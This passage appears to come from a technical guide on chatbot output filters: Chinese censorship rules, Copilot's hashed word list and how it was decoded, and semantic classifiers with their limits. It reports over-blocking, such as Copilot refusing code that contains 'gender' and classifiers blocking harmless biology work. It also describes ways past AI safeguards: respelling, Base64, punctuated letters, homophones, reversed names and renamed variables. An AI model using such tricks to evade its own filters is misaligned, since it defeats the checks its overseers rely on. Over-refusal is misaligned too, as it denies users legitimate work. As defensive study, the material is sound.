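The appendix is for reference and describes the list as preparation for a safety assessment, so the figure of 10,000 is not a legal minimum for a working filter. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as recommended, not mandatory. It still matters because its stated purposes include supporting companies' registration of their services with the authorities. CSET, the research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive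 industry. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard.

The standard's other targets help explain why companies add filters outside the model. At least 90 percent of the model's unprocessed answers to risky test questions must be free of the listed risks. A model could therefore pass while failing on one question in ten, but under the Measures the company is responsible for every answer. An outside filter can catch some of those failures.

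Blocking too much also counts against a company. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, and a simple keyword filter would probably block many acceptable answers to them.

### When the model itself runs on the device

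The Chinese standard also covers models small enough to run on a phone or laptop without a server. Companies must check the model's output on the device with keyword lists or similar technology, keep logs of the results, and update the lists whenever the device goes online. This protects ordinary users from most accidental violations, but the users it is supposed to restrict have the model, the filter and the list on their own devices.

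A company can train the restriction into the model instead of relying on a separate filter. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted when people ran it on their own computers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. In 97 percent of these cases, R1 gave a standard answer favourable to China instead of openly refusing.

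When a restriction is trained into the model, users have no list to find and no filter to switch off. But the model can still produce the forbidden text. The researchers found a way of prompting R1 that bypassed the restriction in about 98 percent of their samples.

### The word list inside GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 GitHub shipped it with a list of 1,170 words that it would neither respond to nor produce. GitHub had converted the words into hashes, so users who inspected the software saw only numbers. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded the list that year.

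A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. Dolan-Gavitt published his decoding tool as *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (2021), and its code contains the function that GitHub used:

1. Start with the number 352,960,512.
2. Multiply it by 33.
3. Combine the result with the numeric code of the word's first character, using an operation called XOR that compares the two numbers bit by bit.
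4. Keep only the last 32 bits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining character.

The word "copilot" becomes e2ff5182, a number written in base 16. Copilot could hash each word in the programmer's file or in its own suggestion and check the result against the list, without storing any readable slurs.

Hashing works well for a long random password because an attacker can't try every possibility, but a blocklist contains words, and there are few enough of those to try them all. Anyone with a dictionary of 500,000 entries can hash every entry in well under a second and see which results appear in the list. Dolan-Gavitt added GitHub's function to John the Ripper, a program that guesses passwords this way.

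The guesses are also reliable, because two different words rarely share a 32-bit hash by chance. Such a hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, so checking a dictionary of 500,000 words against all 1,170 entries would produce about 0.14 false matches on average.

Stronger hashing would not have helped much. Copilot's hashes had no salt, which is extra random text that prevents attackers from using tables calculated in advance. A filter on the user's device needs the salt to check words, so the user would have had it too. A deliberately slow hash function would have delayed Copilot as well as attackers. If each hash took a tenth of a second, trying 500,000 words would take about 14 hours, but Copilot would need ten seconds to check a 100-word suggestion.

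The router company would be worse off than GitHub if it put its hashed list on users' devices, since the list has only one entry and competitors may already suspect that it is the name of a flower. A competitor could hash a thousand flower names and check them against the list in almost no time. If the list stays on the server, a competitor has to test guesses by asking the chatbot questions, which is slower and which the company may notice.

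The decoded list included offensive terms but also many ordinary ones. NYU's *Banned* mentions "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". A programmer writing election software or making a map of the Middle East would need several of these words. Dolan-Gavitt described the approach as "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries served more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

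In later years users reported similar trouble with "gender" and "sex". In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub, one user complained that Copilot stopped working on most files that contained such words. Another, who worked in the fashion industry, said age and gender are basic to how the industry's software classifies customers. One reply suggested getting around the filter by adding "x_" to the front of a word.

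A thread on the discussion network Lemmy, *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*, contains more examples. Its opening post claims that Copilot refuses to help with names that begin with "trans_", which some programmers use for transactional data. Another user, who was writing a script to detect slurs, said Copilot would not help until the list was gone from the file. In another copy of the thread, a user reported that only Copilot's autocomplete failed on "gender", not its separate chat.

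None of these complaints and informal tests shows that the 2021 list caused the failures. They also concern older versions of Copilot. It is unclear whether the product still stops at any of these words in late 2026.

### Filters that users set up for themselves

Filtering on the device works well if the person who wants the block is also the person reading the text. The server still sends the blocked word, and the reader could find it with the developer tools. This doesn't matter if the reader is just tired of seeing "delve", because the word isn't secret and they have no reason to look for it.

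A browser extension or a user script (a short program that the browser runs on chosen pages) can filter the chatbot's output on the user's device. The script waits for the chat page to change, searches the new text for the user's phrases, and deletes, replaces or covers them. Because chatbots stream their answers, the script should check the whole paragraph again after each change, or it will miss a word that arrives in two pieces. It doesn't need to delay the text, because a word that appears for a fraction of a second does no harm here.

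A script on the user's device applies the same rule to every answer, including those in which the model would have ignored an instruction to avoid the phrase. It can also cover several chatbots at once. The list of blocked phrases can stay on the user's computer, which matters if it contains something personal, such as the name of a former partner or a disease the user would rather not read about.

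A filter script in the user's browser changes only the display. The original answer stays in the conversation on the server, so the phrase remains in the model's input and the model may repeat it. If the page's copy button takes the text from the original answer, the phrase will reappear when the user pastes the answer into an email. A redesign of the chat page can also stop the script from working until somebody updates it.

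An extension that can change a chat page can also read it, so a dishonest one could collect everything the user discusses with the chatbot. A short script that the user can read and understand is safer than an unknown extension that does the same job.

Programmers and writers who use AI inside an editor can filter the file instead of the display. Many editors can run an automatic command, called a hook, each time the user saves. A hook could replace every em dash in a draft with a comma, or prevent the user from saving a report that contains a client's name. Changes made this way are in the file itself, so they remain when the text is copied.

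A hook's mistakes matter more than those of a display script, because the hook changes the text permanently, while the user can undo a script's bad replacement by switching the script off. Replacing every em dash with a comma would also change the dashes in quotations, and a comma does not always fit. In code, replacing a word can break a program that uses it as a name. A cautious user could have the hook only mark each match, then make the changes by hand.

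A filter on the user's device is unreliable when one person sets it and another reads the text. A parent can install a filtering extension on a child's laptop, and an employer can prevent staff from removing one from a work computer. These measures reduce accidental exposure, but a child who is curious about a hidden word can open the same chatbot on a friend's phone.

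## How respelling, encoding and translation get past a phrase list

A filter on the server keeps the blocklist and the blocked text away from users, but users still influence what the model writes. A competitor who suspects that the router company is hiding a name can ask the chatbot to write it differently. A filter that searches for "Larkspur" will miss "L4rkspur" in the answer, but a reader will still recognize the name.

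Respelling, encoding and translation get past a phrase filter because it only checks for identical characters, so it misses a word written with "4" in place of "a". The model can recognise a changed form of a word, and often produce one, because its training text included misspellings, codes and many languages. The reader can also recognise the changed form or look it up.

Changing the form of a phrase works only if the model can handle the new form. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested several models on harmless text in various ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on the easy ones, but every model struggled with the harder ones, and the study concluded that models can decode only ciphers that occur in their training text. Small models fail even on common codes. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*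 (2026), models often reported decoding a message but then answered a question that wasn't in it, as when Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

These tests measured how well models read disguised text, not how well they write it, and today's strongest models can probably handle more ciphers. A defender should still start with the well-known disguises, because models are more likely to make mistakes with obscure ones.

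### Four disguises for one name

| Disguise | What the answer contains | What would catch it | Harmless text it might block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | L4rkspur | Converting digits and symbols to the letters they resemble | Part numbers |
| Inserted punctuation | L.a.r.k.s.p.u.r | Removing punctuation and spaces | "We heard a lark. Spurred on, we kept walking." |
| Base64 | TGFya3NwdXI= | Decoding the text before the search | An encoded file that mentions Larkspur, California |
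| Translation | pied-d'alouette | Listing foreign names, or translating the answer | A French customer's question about the flower |

Converting "4" to "a" is simple and carries little risk of false matches for a long name like "Larkspur". But if the codename were "Ark", the part number "4RK-200" would become "ark-200" and trigger the filter. Some characters can also stand for more than one letter, such as "1" for "l" or "i", so the filter has to try each possibility.

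Letters from other alphabets cause similar trouble. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code. A filter can convert look-alikes to Latin letters, but some Russian words will then match blocked words by mistake, as "сор", which means litter, would match "cop".

Blocking a plain misspelling such as "Larkspir" requires approximate matching, which flags words that differ from the listed one by a letter or so. Replacing one letter of "Larkspur" gives 200 possible strings (8 positions times 25 letters), and hardly any of them are real words. But if the listed word were "Ark", the same rule would block "art", "arm" and "ask".

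Removing all punctuation and spaces can join unrelated words, so a narrower rule joins letters only if each one stands alone. It would leave "a lark. Spurred" intact but miss "Lar.ksp.ur". According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024), users got DeepSeek V3 to give a detailed Western account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests by having it put full stops between the letters.

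A blocklist can't hold every variant. If each of the eight letters in "Larkspur" has three look-alikes, and each of the seven gaps between letters can be empty or contain a dot, a hyphen or a space, the word has 4¹⁵ versions, about 1.07 billion. AWS and Microsoft allow 10,000 entries. Normalisation reduces all of these versions to one string, but only if the engineers anticipated each kind of change.

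### Base64

Base64 is a standard way to write any data using 64 common characters. It converts every three bytes, or three letters of plain English, into four characters of six bits each. If the last group is short, equals signs fill the gap. "Larkspur" has eight letters, so it becomes twelve characters, including one equals sign.

Adding "TGFya3NwdXI=" to the blocklist would achieve little, because Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters and the result depends on where the name falls within those groups. With one space in front, "Larkspur" becomes "IExhcmtzcHVy". The filter should instead find any text that could be Base64, decode it and search the result.

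Chance matches are extremely unlikely for a long name. If the decoded text is random, the probability that "Larkspur" starts at a given position, in any mix of capital and small letters, is about one in 72 quadrillion. For "Ark" it is one in two million, so the name would appear about once, on average, in every two decoded one-megabyte pictures. A false positive for "Larkspur" is more likely to come from a file that contains the word, such as an encoded backup of a router's settings that includes the customer's address.

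GitHub, a site where programmers share code, applies this idea to passwords and access keys that people upload by accident. In February 2025, it began to detect Base64 versions of its own access keys (GitHub, 2025). By that November, the scanner also covered keys from other cloud providers (GitHub, *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more*, 2025). These keys are easy to scan for because they are long and have a fixed format, so they seldom resemble anything else.

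### Spotting disguised text without decoding it

A filter can also look for text that seems encoded, whatever it contains. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by counting characters per token. A tokeniser gives common words their own tokens but splits unfamiliar strings into short pieces. In the paper's example, 613 characters of English took 128 of GPT-4o's tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifted each letter three places along the alphabet, the same text took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

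Researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each one in five ways: shifting the letters with a cipher, replacing letters with digits, reversing the text, encoding it in binary and encoding it in Base64. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, a threshold of 2.92 characters per token separated ordinary from disguised text with 99.8 percent accuracy. The method worked on passages as short as about three tokens, so a filter can move a small window along an answer to find a disguised word in an ordinary sentence.

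This accuracy is less impressive for a filter that sees mostly ordinary text. Five-sixths of the test texts were disguised, so if all the errors were on ordinary texts, the filter wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of those. At that rate, the router company would lose about 600 of its 50,000 weekly answers. A support chatbot's legitimate answers can also include strings that look encoded, such as serial numbers, Wi-Fi passwords and long links.

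The method also did not reliably distinguish disguised English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan solved this by adding the older GPT-2 tokeniser, which splits each character from such scripts into several tokens, so the filter can identify the script first. They did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic.

### Translation

The French name for larkspur, "pied-d'alouette", means "lark's foot", and no character-level rule converts one name into the other. The company could add the French name to its blocklist, but it would need the names in every language the model can write. It would also need synonyms, since larkspur is also called "dauphinelle" in French.

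Alternatively, the filter could translate each answer into English before searching it. This takes time, and the translation might use "delphinium", the name of a close relative, instead of "larkspur", so the filter would miss it. Adding translations to the list can also cause false positives when a translated word has more than one meaning. If the codename were "Ark", the list would need the French "arche", which also means "arch", and the filter would block directions that name the Grande Arche in Paris.

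### When the question is disguised but the answer is not

Respelling, encoding or translating a phrase gets it past a filter only if the phrase is still disguised when the filter searches the text. Typing "reyam divad", which is "David Mayer" backwards, failed against ChatGPT's filter in 2024 because a correct answer still had to contain the name in its normal spelling.

Other users' tests fit this explanation. In DevelopSense's *Voldemort Syndrome* (2024), a software tester describes an answer that stopped after "David", just before the surname. In the OpenAI forum thread *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a user reported that ChatGPT understood the name in Base64, and took this as a sign that the block was in the application and not in the model. That conclusion is reasonable, because a model that had learned to avoid the person would probably have reacted to the name after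 decoding it.

Ablove and colleagues saw the same thing in Kimi. In a question, they reversed the letters of "Tank Man", the nickname of the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. The question passed the input filter, but Kimi restored the name and used it in a web search. The service blocked the query after the search.

An input filter is easier to get past than the system as a whole. If the router company checks only questions, a reversed name will pass, and the chatbot can answer with "Larkspur" in plain letters. If the company also checks answers, the user has to get the model to keep the name disguised in its reply.

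### The tests on Chinese chatbots

In their study of five Chinese chatbots, Ablove and colleagues also tried to get past every input and output block they had found. Of their 240 queries, 41 had triggered an input block on at least one service and 197 an output block, with some overlap. Simple substitutions got past the filters in every case, and the chatbots gave answers relevant to the original questions.

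In English, the researchers changed letters within sensitive words, and in Chinese they replaced characters with others that sound the same. Getting past output blocks required substitutes in the answer itself, such as abbreviations in place of sensitive names.

The researchers found that every query blocked at the input stage contained at least one keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. When they changed those words, the question passed with its meaning intact. This is the clearest evidence of keyword matching, because a filter that judged meaning should have allowed an isolated name and blocked the disguised question.

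The input and output filters also seem to share some keywords. In the output tests, 36 percent of the final queries contained at least one keyword that an input filter blocked. These keywords included "Great Firewall" on Kimi and "The Song of Grass Mud Horse" on DeepSeek. "Grass mud horse" is a disguise that the censors evidently learned to recognize. The Chinese words sound like an obscene insult, and internet users adopted the animal as a symbol of resistance to censorship.

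Changing the language or script sometimes got a question past the filter. Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but Qwen answered both more often than not in Chinese. Kimi blocked five questions at the input stage in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. In Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, it blocked four of them but let through "Who is the leader of China?" Some of the characters in that question differ between the scripts, so a word list without the Traditional version would explain the difference.

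The researchers got the perfect score by revising their substitutions until one worked, with help from three experts on Chinese censorship, so a user's first attempt might fail. The score also doesn't prove that the companies used only word lists, because a classifier that relies heavily on certain words could fail in the same way. The companies may also have improved their filters since March 2025.

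### What it costs to catch substitutes

Well before the age of chatbots, users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, were replacing censored words with homophones, words that sound alike. A well-known example is "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonise", a slang term for censoring. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) automated the practice and measured the burden it would place on a censor.

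Chinese is well suited to replacing characters with others that sound alike. The 12,166 characters in the researchers' sample of posts shared only 419 sounds, ignoring tone, or about 29 characters per sound. Their program built substitutes from common characters and chose one at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates each time, so that censors could not block them all by adding one word to the list.

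They applied it to 608 posts that Weibo had censored. Most readers understood 99 percent of the altered posts, which stayed online three times as long as the originals did when reposted. Weibo eventually removed the altered and original posts at the same rate, probably because people also review posts there.

Blocking every homophone of the censored keywords would have caught an estimated 20 million posts a day, a fifth of all posts on the site. Sorting out the harmless posts by hand would have taken about 15 hours of work a day for each keyword. For 1,000 keywords, that is 15,000 hours a day, or nearly 1,900 people working eight-hour shifts. A language model could now do much of this reading, so the labour estimate is out of date, but false positives remain a problem for any filter that only matches strings.

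Adding a popular substitute to the list also blocks people from using it in its original sense. Chinese internet users have used Winnie the Pooh to refer to Xi Jinping. After the e-reader maker Boox switched its AI assistant from Microsoft's service to a Chinese model, the assistant blocked even mentions of the bear, The Decoder reported.

### Copilot's filter for copied code

A filter can block a single word, as the router company wants, or use an enormous collection of text as its blocklist. GitHub Copilot has an optional filter of the second kind, separate from the list of offensive words that Dolan-Gavitt decoded. It is meant to stop Copilot from reproducing other people's code, which may carry a licence that restricts its use.

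In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested GitHub's filter as it worked at the time. GitHub said the filter compared each suggestion and the code around it with public code on the site, ignoring spaces, and hid the suggestion if about 150 characters matched or nearly matched.

One test used a famous function from the video game Quake that quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number. When the researchers gave Copilot the start of the function with its original variable names, Copilot stopped before completing it. After they translated the names into French, changing "number" to "nombre" and "threehalfs" to "trois_moitie", Copilot completed the function and the filter didn't block it. Spanish names also worked.

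Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, so the French version was functionally the same code. But the names recur every line or two, and each change interrupts the match before it reaches 150 characters. A French programmer could get past the filter by accident, by naming variables in French.

### MemFree

GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one, called MemFree, to study the problem on open models. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it match a sequence on a list drawn from the model's training data. If they do, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

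The training data came to about 800 gigabytes, too much to search at every step, so MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To check a new sequence, it runs the same functions and looks at the bits they pick. If any of them is 0, the sequence is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, it is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits.

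The number of bits needed per entry depends on the acceptable rate of false positives, *f*:

bits per entry = −ln(*f*) / (ln 2)²

At a rate of 1 percent, this is about 9.6 bits, however long the sequences are. Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by leaving out rare sequences, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times. Their filter used 1.6 gigabytes and could check 10,000 sequences in about a twentieth of a second.

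GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages from its training data word for word without MemFree, and only four with it. Those four were not on the list because each appeared fewer than ten times in the data.

The filter also blocked harmless text. The official name of a law, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, can fill ten tokens. In a collection of US bill summaries, 89 percent of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked sequence, so a model using MemFree could not have reproduced them exactly. The filter often blocked text in other languages too, because GPT-Neo's tokeniser was designed for English and splits foreign words into many pieces. In one Russian collection, it blocked 43 percent of all ten-token sequences, compared with 1 to 5 percent in most of the English ones.

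### Near copies that nobody asked for

MemFree stopped exact copying, but many of its outputs were still very close to the original. Most 50-token passages needed fewer than five changes to get past the filter. When MemFree rejects a token, the next most likely one is often a small variation, such as "&" for "and", a different punctuation mark or a misspelling. The model can then return to the memorised text, and another full match isn't possible until several tokens later.

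Copilot showed the same pattern. When Ippolito and colleagues gave it the beginning of a widely copied text, without asking for any change, it sometimes continued with odd capitals, small mistakes or different spacing, and the filter let the result through. In a standard software licence, for example, it wrote "AS" and "OR" in capitals. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the filter hides exact copies and users see only the copies that happen to contain an error.

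Counting only exact copies therefore understates how much a model copies. Even without a filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included near copies. They caution that their similarity measure could count too many or too few.

The router company could see a similar effect if it blocks "Larkspur" during generation. A model with a strong tendency to write the name may produce "Larkspurr" or "Lark Spur" instead, even if no customer asks for a different spelling. An output filter or a test that checks only for the exact name would miss these variants.

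The wider problem of copying remains. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long, nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from commercial models despite their safeguards.

### GitHub's current rule

Copilot's filter has changed since the 2022 study, but its basic rule is similar. According to GitHub, users can allow or block suggestions that match public code. If they choose to block them, most Copilot products check each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, and hide any match or near match. GitHub already promised to catch near matches in 2022, when the French names got through, so the wording alone does not show that the filter has become stricter.

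Users who allow matches can see where the code came from, an option that GitHub (2023) first offered as a test. GitHub says less than 1 percent of suggestions match public code. It updates its index of that code only every few months, so very recent code may be missing.

Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks in the background, does not block matching code even if the user has chosen to block it, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). The agent instead highlights the code in the session log with a link to the original, so a programmer who relies on the block has to read the log.

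## Filters that judge meaning, and the proven limits of filtering

Translating a few variable names was enough to get past Copilot's filter for copied code. Developers build classifiers that judge meaning to avoid that weakness. Such a classifier could block a hint that the router is named after a flower and still allow a delivery address in Larkspur, California.

### Teaching a classifier what to block

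Most of these classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the chatbot they guard. Developers train them on examples of allowed and forbidden text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic produces these examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. One version lists high-school chemistry as permitted and the purification of certain chemicals as restricted. A language model writes questions and answers on each subject, and software then rewords and translates them so that the classifier learns from the same content in many forms.

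The router company's rules might permit mentions of gardening, Californian addresses and current products, and restrict any hint of an unannounced router. The company may not need to train a classifier to apply them, because some open classifiers, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, accept a policy that the operator writes.

A classifier can read the question, the answer or both. "Yes, in March" reveals when Larkspur is coming out only if it follows a question such as "Is Larkspur coming out soon?" Anthropic's first system judged questions and answers separately, and testers found answers that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question.

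### Scoring an unfinished answer

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) distinguishes full detection, which waits for the complete answer, from partial detection, which scores the text as it arrives. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on a classifier from the start-up Astroware AI, describes two kinds of error that partial detection adds. The filter can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has read the harmful part.

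After each token *t*, HaloGuard calculates a probability pₜ that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the answer at the first token where

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

The first condition catches very short answers, and the second catches answers that turn harmful gradually. Suppose a version for the router company checks "Our next router arrives in March" word by word and gives these invented scores: "Our" 0.05, "next" 0.30, "router" 0.55, "arrives" 0.74, "in" 0.78. The last two exceed 0.70, so the filter stops the answer at "in". The customer never sees the month but may already have read that a new router is coming. A single limit of 0.50 would have stopped the answer at "router", but it would also have blocked "Our next router workshop is on Friday", which begins the same way.

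Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to predict, from each partial answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If half the answers that begin a certain way turn out to be harmful, training pushes that beginning's score towards 50 percent, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that such beginnings can score as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not stop an answer.

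HaloGuard's first version learned to judge the question instead of the answer. Nearly 98 percent of the unsafe answers in its training data were unsafe from the first token, so it could do well without using the rest of the answer. When Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, it classified only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. A classifier with this fault would block "I can't comment on future products" because the customer had asked about future products. Further training on matched pairs reduced false positives on six English benchmarks from 1,465 to 912.

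Individual words can still mislead such a classifier. HaloGuard sometimes reacted to "coke" meaning the drink or "shoot" meaning photography. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, the improved version missed 30 percent of the harmful answers and flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones. People can also disagree about the right verdict. Lenin and colleagues attributed 19 percent of an intermediate version's errors to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18 percent to disagreements about policy, counting some errors under more than one cause.

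The software around the classifier can fail too. In Anthropic's first public test, the classifier flagged harmful text that one participant had elicited, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through. This made it seem that the participant had defeated the whole system.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more forbidden text but also blocks more harmless text. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. Their first prototype put security first and refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74 percent. With the improved method and rules that covered only chemical weapons, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. Much of this last improvement probably came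 from covering a narrower subject. At these rates, the router company would lose about 22,000 of its 50,000 weekly answers with the prototype, 870 with the improved version and 190 with the narrower rules.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the model's classifiers to err on the side of blocking. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), they blocked almost all biology questions at first, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic reported that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, including justified blocks. Users in affected fields noticed them more. SC Media quoted IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post.

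In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology blocks by about 85 percent in its tests. Much professional work in virology and drug design is still blocked in Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. At the router company, an engineer's article about Larkspur could trigger a block on an ordinary question.

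In most cases, a weaker Claude model answers the blocked question, so a false positive inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. The router company could do something similar by passing suspicious questions to a second chatbot that has only the public support articles. The customer would still get an answer, and the second chatbot could not leak the name because it would not have access to it.

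### What a classifier costs to run

The improved 2025 classifiers increased the computation needed to run Anthropic's model by 23.7 percent. A single classifier that read questions and answers together used 50 percent more computation than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation by checking all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. OpenAI's biology safeguards similarly start with a fast classifier that determines whether the subject is biology.

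The first stage that takes the least computation is a linear probe, which reuses numbers the chatbot's model has already calculated while writing. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the scores of the probe and a separate classifier.

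| Anthropic's system | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1 percent to computation and cuts the refusal rate by 87 percent, from the original 0.38 percent to about 0.05 percent. The new design's own improvement in refusals is smaller, because the paper's table lists a rate of only 0.073 percent for a rebuilt version of the old system. The reduction in computation is much larger and clearer. Claude Opus 5 also uses a probe followed by a second model, according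 to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

A company that rents its model usually cannot read the model's internal numbers, so it needs a separate classifier. One such classifier, HaloGuard, can check 64 answers at once on an Nvidia H100 chip. Each round of checks takes 23.7 milliseconds, so each answer uses 0.37 milliseconds of chip time per token, but its result takes the full 23.7 to arrive. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds. If HaloGuard checked every token separately, a 300-token answer would take about seven seconds instead of six.

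### Does DeepSeek block words or meanings?

DeepSeek may already use a filter of this kind. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes a November 2025 test in which testers asked the chatbot, in Traditional Chinese, hundreds of questions about labour rights. DeepSeek often began an answer and then deleted it. The testers reworded the same content and noted which versions survived. They concluded that DeepSeek blocks regions of meaning, regardless of wording.

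Gazzetta describes four boundaries on what DeepSeek would discuss. DeepSeek discussed social pressure as a technical problem but not as a threat to rulers, and strikes but not lasting organisations such as independent unions. It explained what official complaint channels do but blocked claims that the channels' creators were cynical. It allowed demands for better pay but not for a change in who holds power.

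The examples do not establish this conclusion, because each pair changes the words along with the meaning. One blocked text included the claim that "accumulated grievances create explosive social energy that threatens regime collapse". The version that passed is about pressure valves and Cantonese soup. A blocklist containing "regime collapse" would also have blocked the first and passed the second. Gazzetta points out that "strike" sometimes passed and sometimes did not, but this shows only that the word alone does not always trigger a block. Other words or combinations of words could explain the difference.

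Chance could also explain some of it. Gazzetta doesn't report any counts, a list of questions or repeated runs. Ablove and colleagues found that output filters in Chinese chatbots often blocked an answer in one run but not in the next. If a filter blocks half of all answers at random, it will block the first version and allow the second in a quarter of pairs.

The earlier evidence of keyword matching is stronger because Ablove and colleagues isolated the words that triggered the input filters. But that evidence covers user input in March 2025, while Gazzetta mainly tested DeepSeek's output eight months later. DeepSeek could have used keywords for questions and a classifier for answers, and the Chinese standard that took effect that November mentions both techniques. A better test would change a sentence's claim while keeping its sensitive words, then do the reverse, running each version many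 times.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Some limits apply however well developers train a classifier. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define censorship as a function *f* that works with a set *P* of permissible texts:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise x′, a replacement that is in P

Censorship is syntactic if *P* depends only on the text's characters, as with a blocklist, and semantic if *P* depends on the text's meaning, as with a rule against revealing an unannounced router.

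Their first argument concerns chatbots that write computer programs. Suppose the router company wants to block every program that prints "Larkspur". For any program A that prints nothing, one can write a second program that runs A and then prints "Larkspur". The second program prints the name only if A finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether A finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

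Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. They argue that checking programs remains hard in practice and give virus detection as an example. The theorem also rules out only a checker that never misses a forbidden program and never blocks a permitted one. A filter that blocked all code would miss no forbidden programs, and a support chatbot for home routers would lose little usefulness with such a filter.

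### Texts that only the user can decode

The second result applies to ordinary text of limited length. It uses invertible transformations, which change each text into another and can be reversed, as encryption can. If "Larkspur ships in March" is forbidden, an encrypted version should be forbidden too when the customer has the key, because it conveys the same thing. Glukhov and colleagues also assume that the model can apply any transformation the user specifies. The proof then runs as follows:

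1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
2. Some transformation turns a forbidden text *y* into a permitted text *z*.
3. The filter sees only *z* and does not know which transformations the user can reverse.
4. The user may be able to recover *y* from *z*, so the filter must forbid *z*.
5. But *z* was a permitted text, which is a contradiction.

So a filter that met this standard would have to permit everything or nothing. The standard is so strict that it would forbid even "The sky is blue", because that sentence could stand for the codename in somebody's private code. The theorem does not show how often a user and a model could make such a code work.

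Disguising text also makes a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised text, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and to 49 percent with the other.

### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument applies to blocklists as well as classifiers. A forbidden text *w* may consist of permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ that the user combines according to a known structure *S*:

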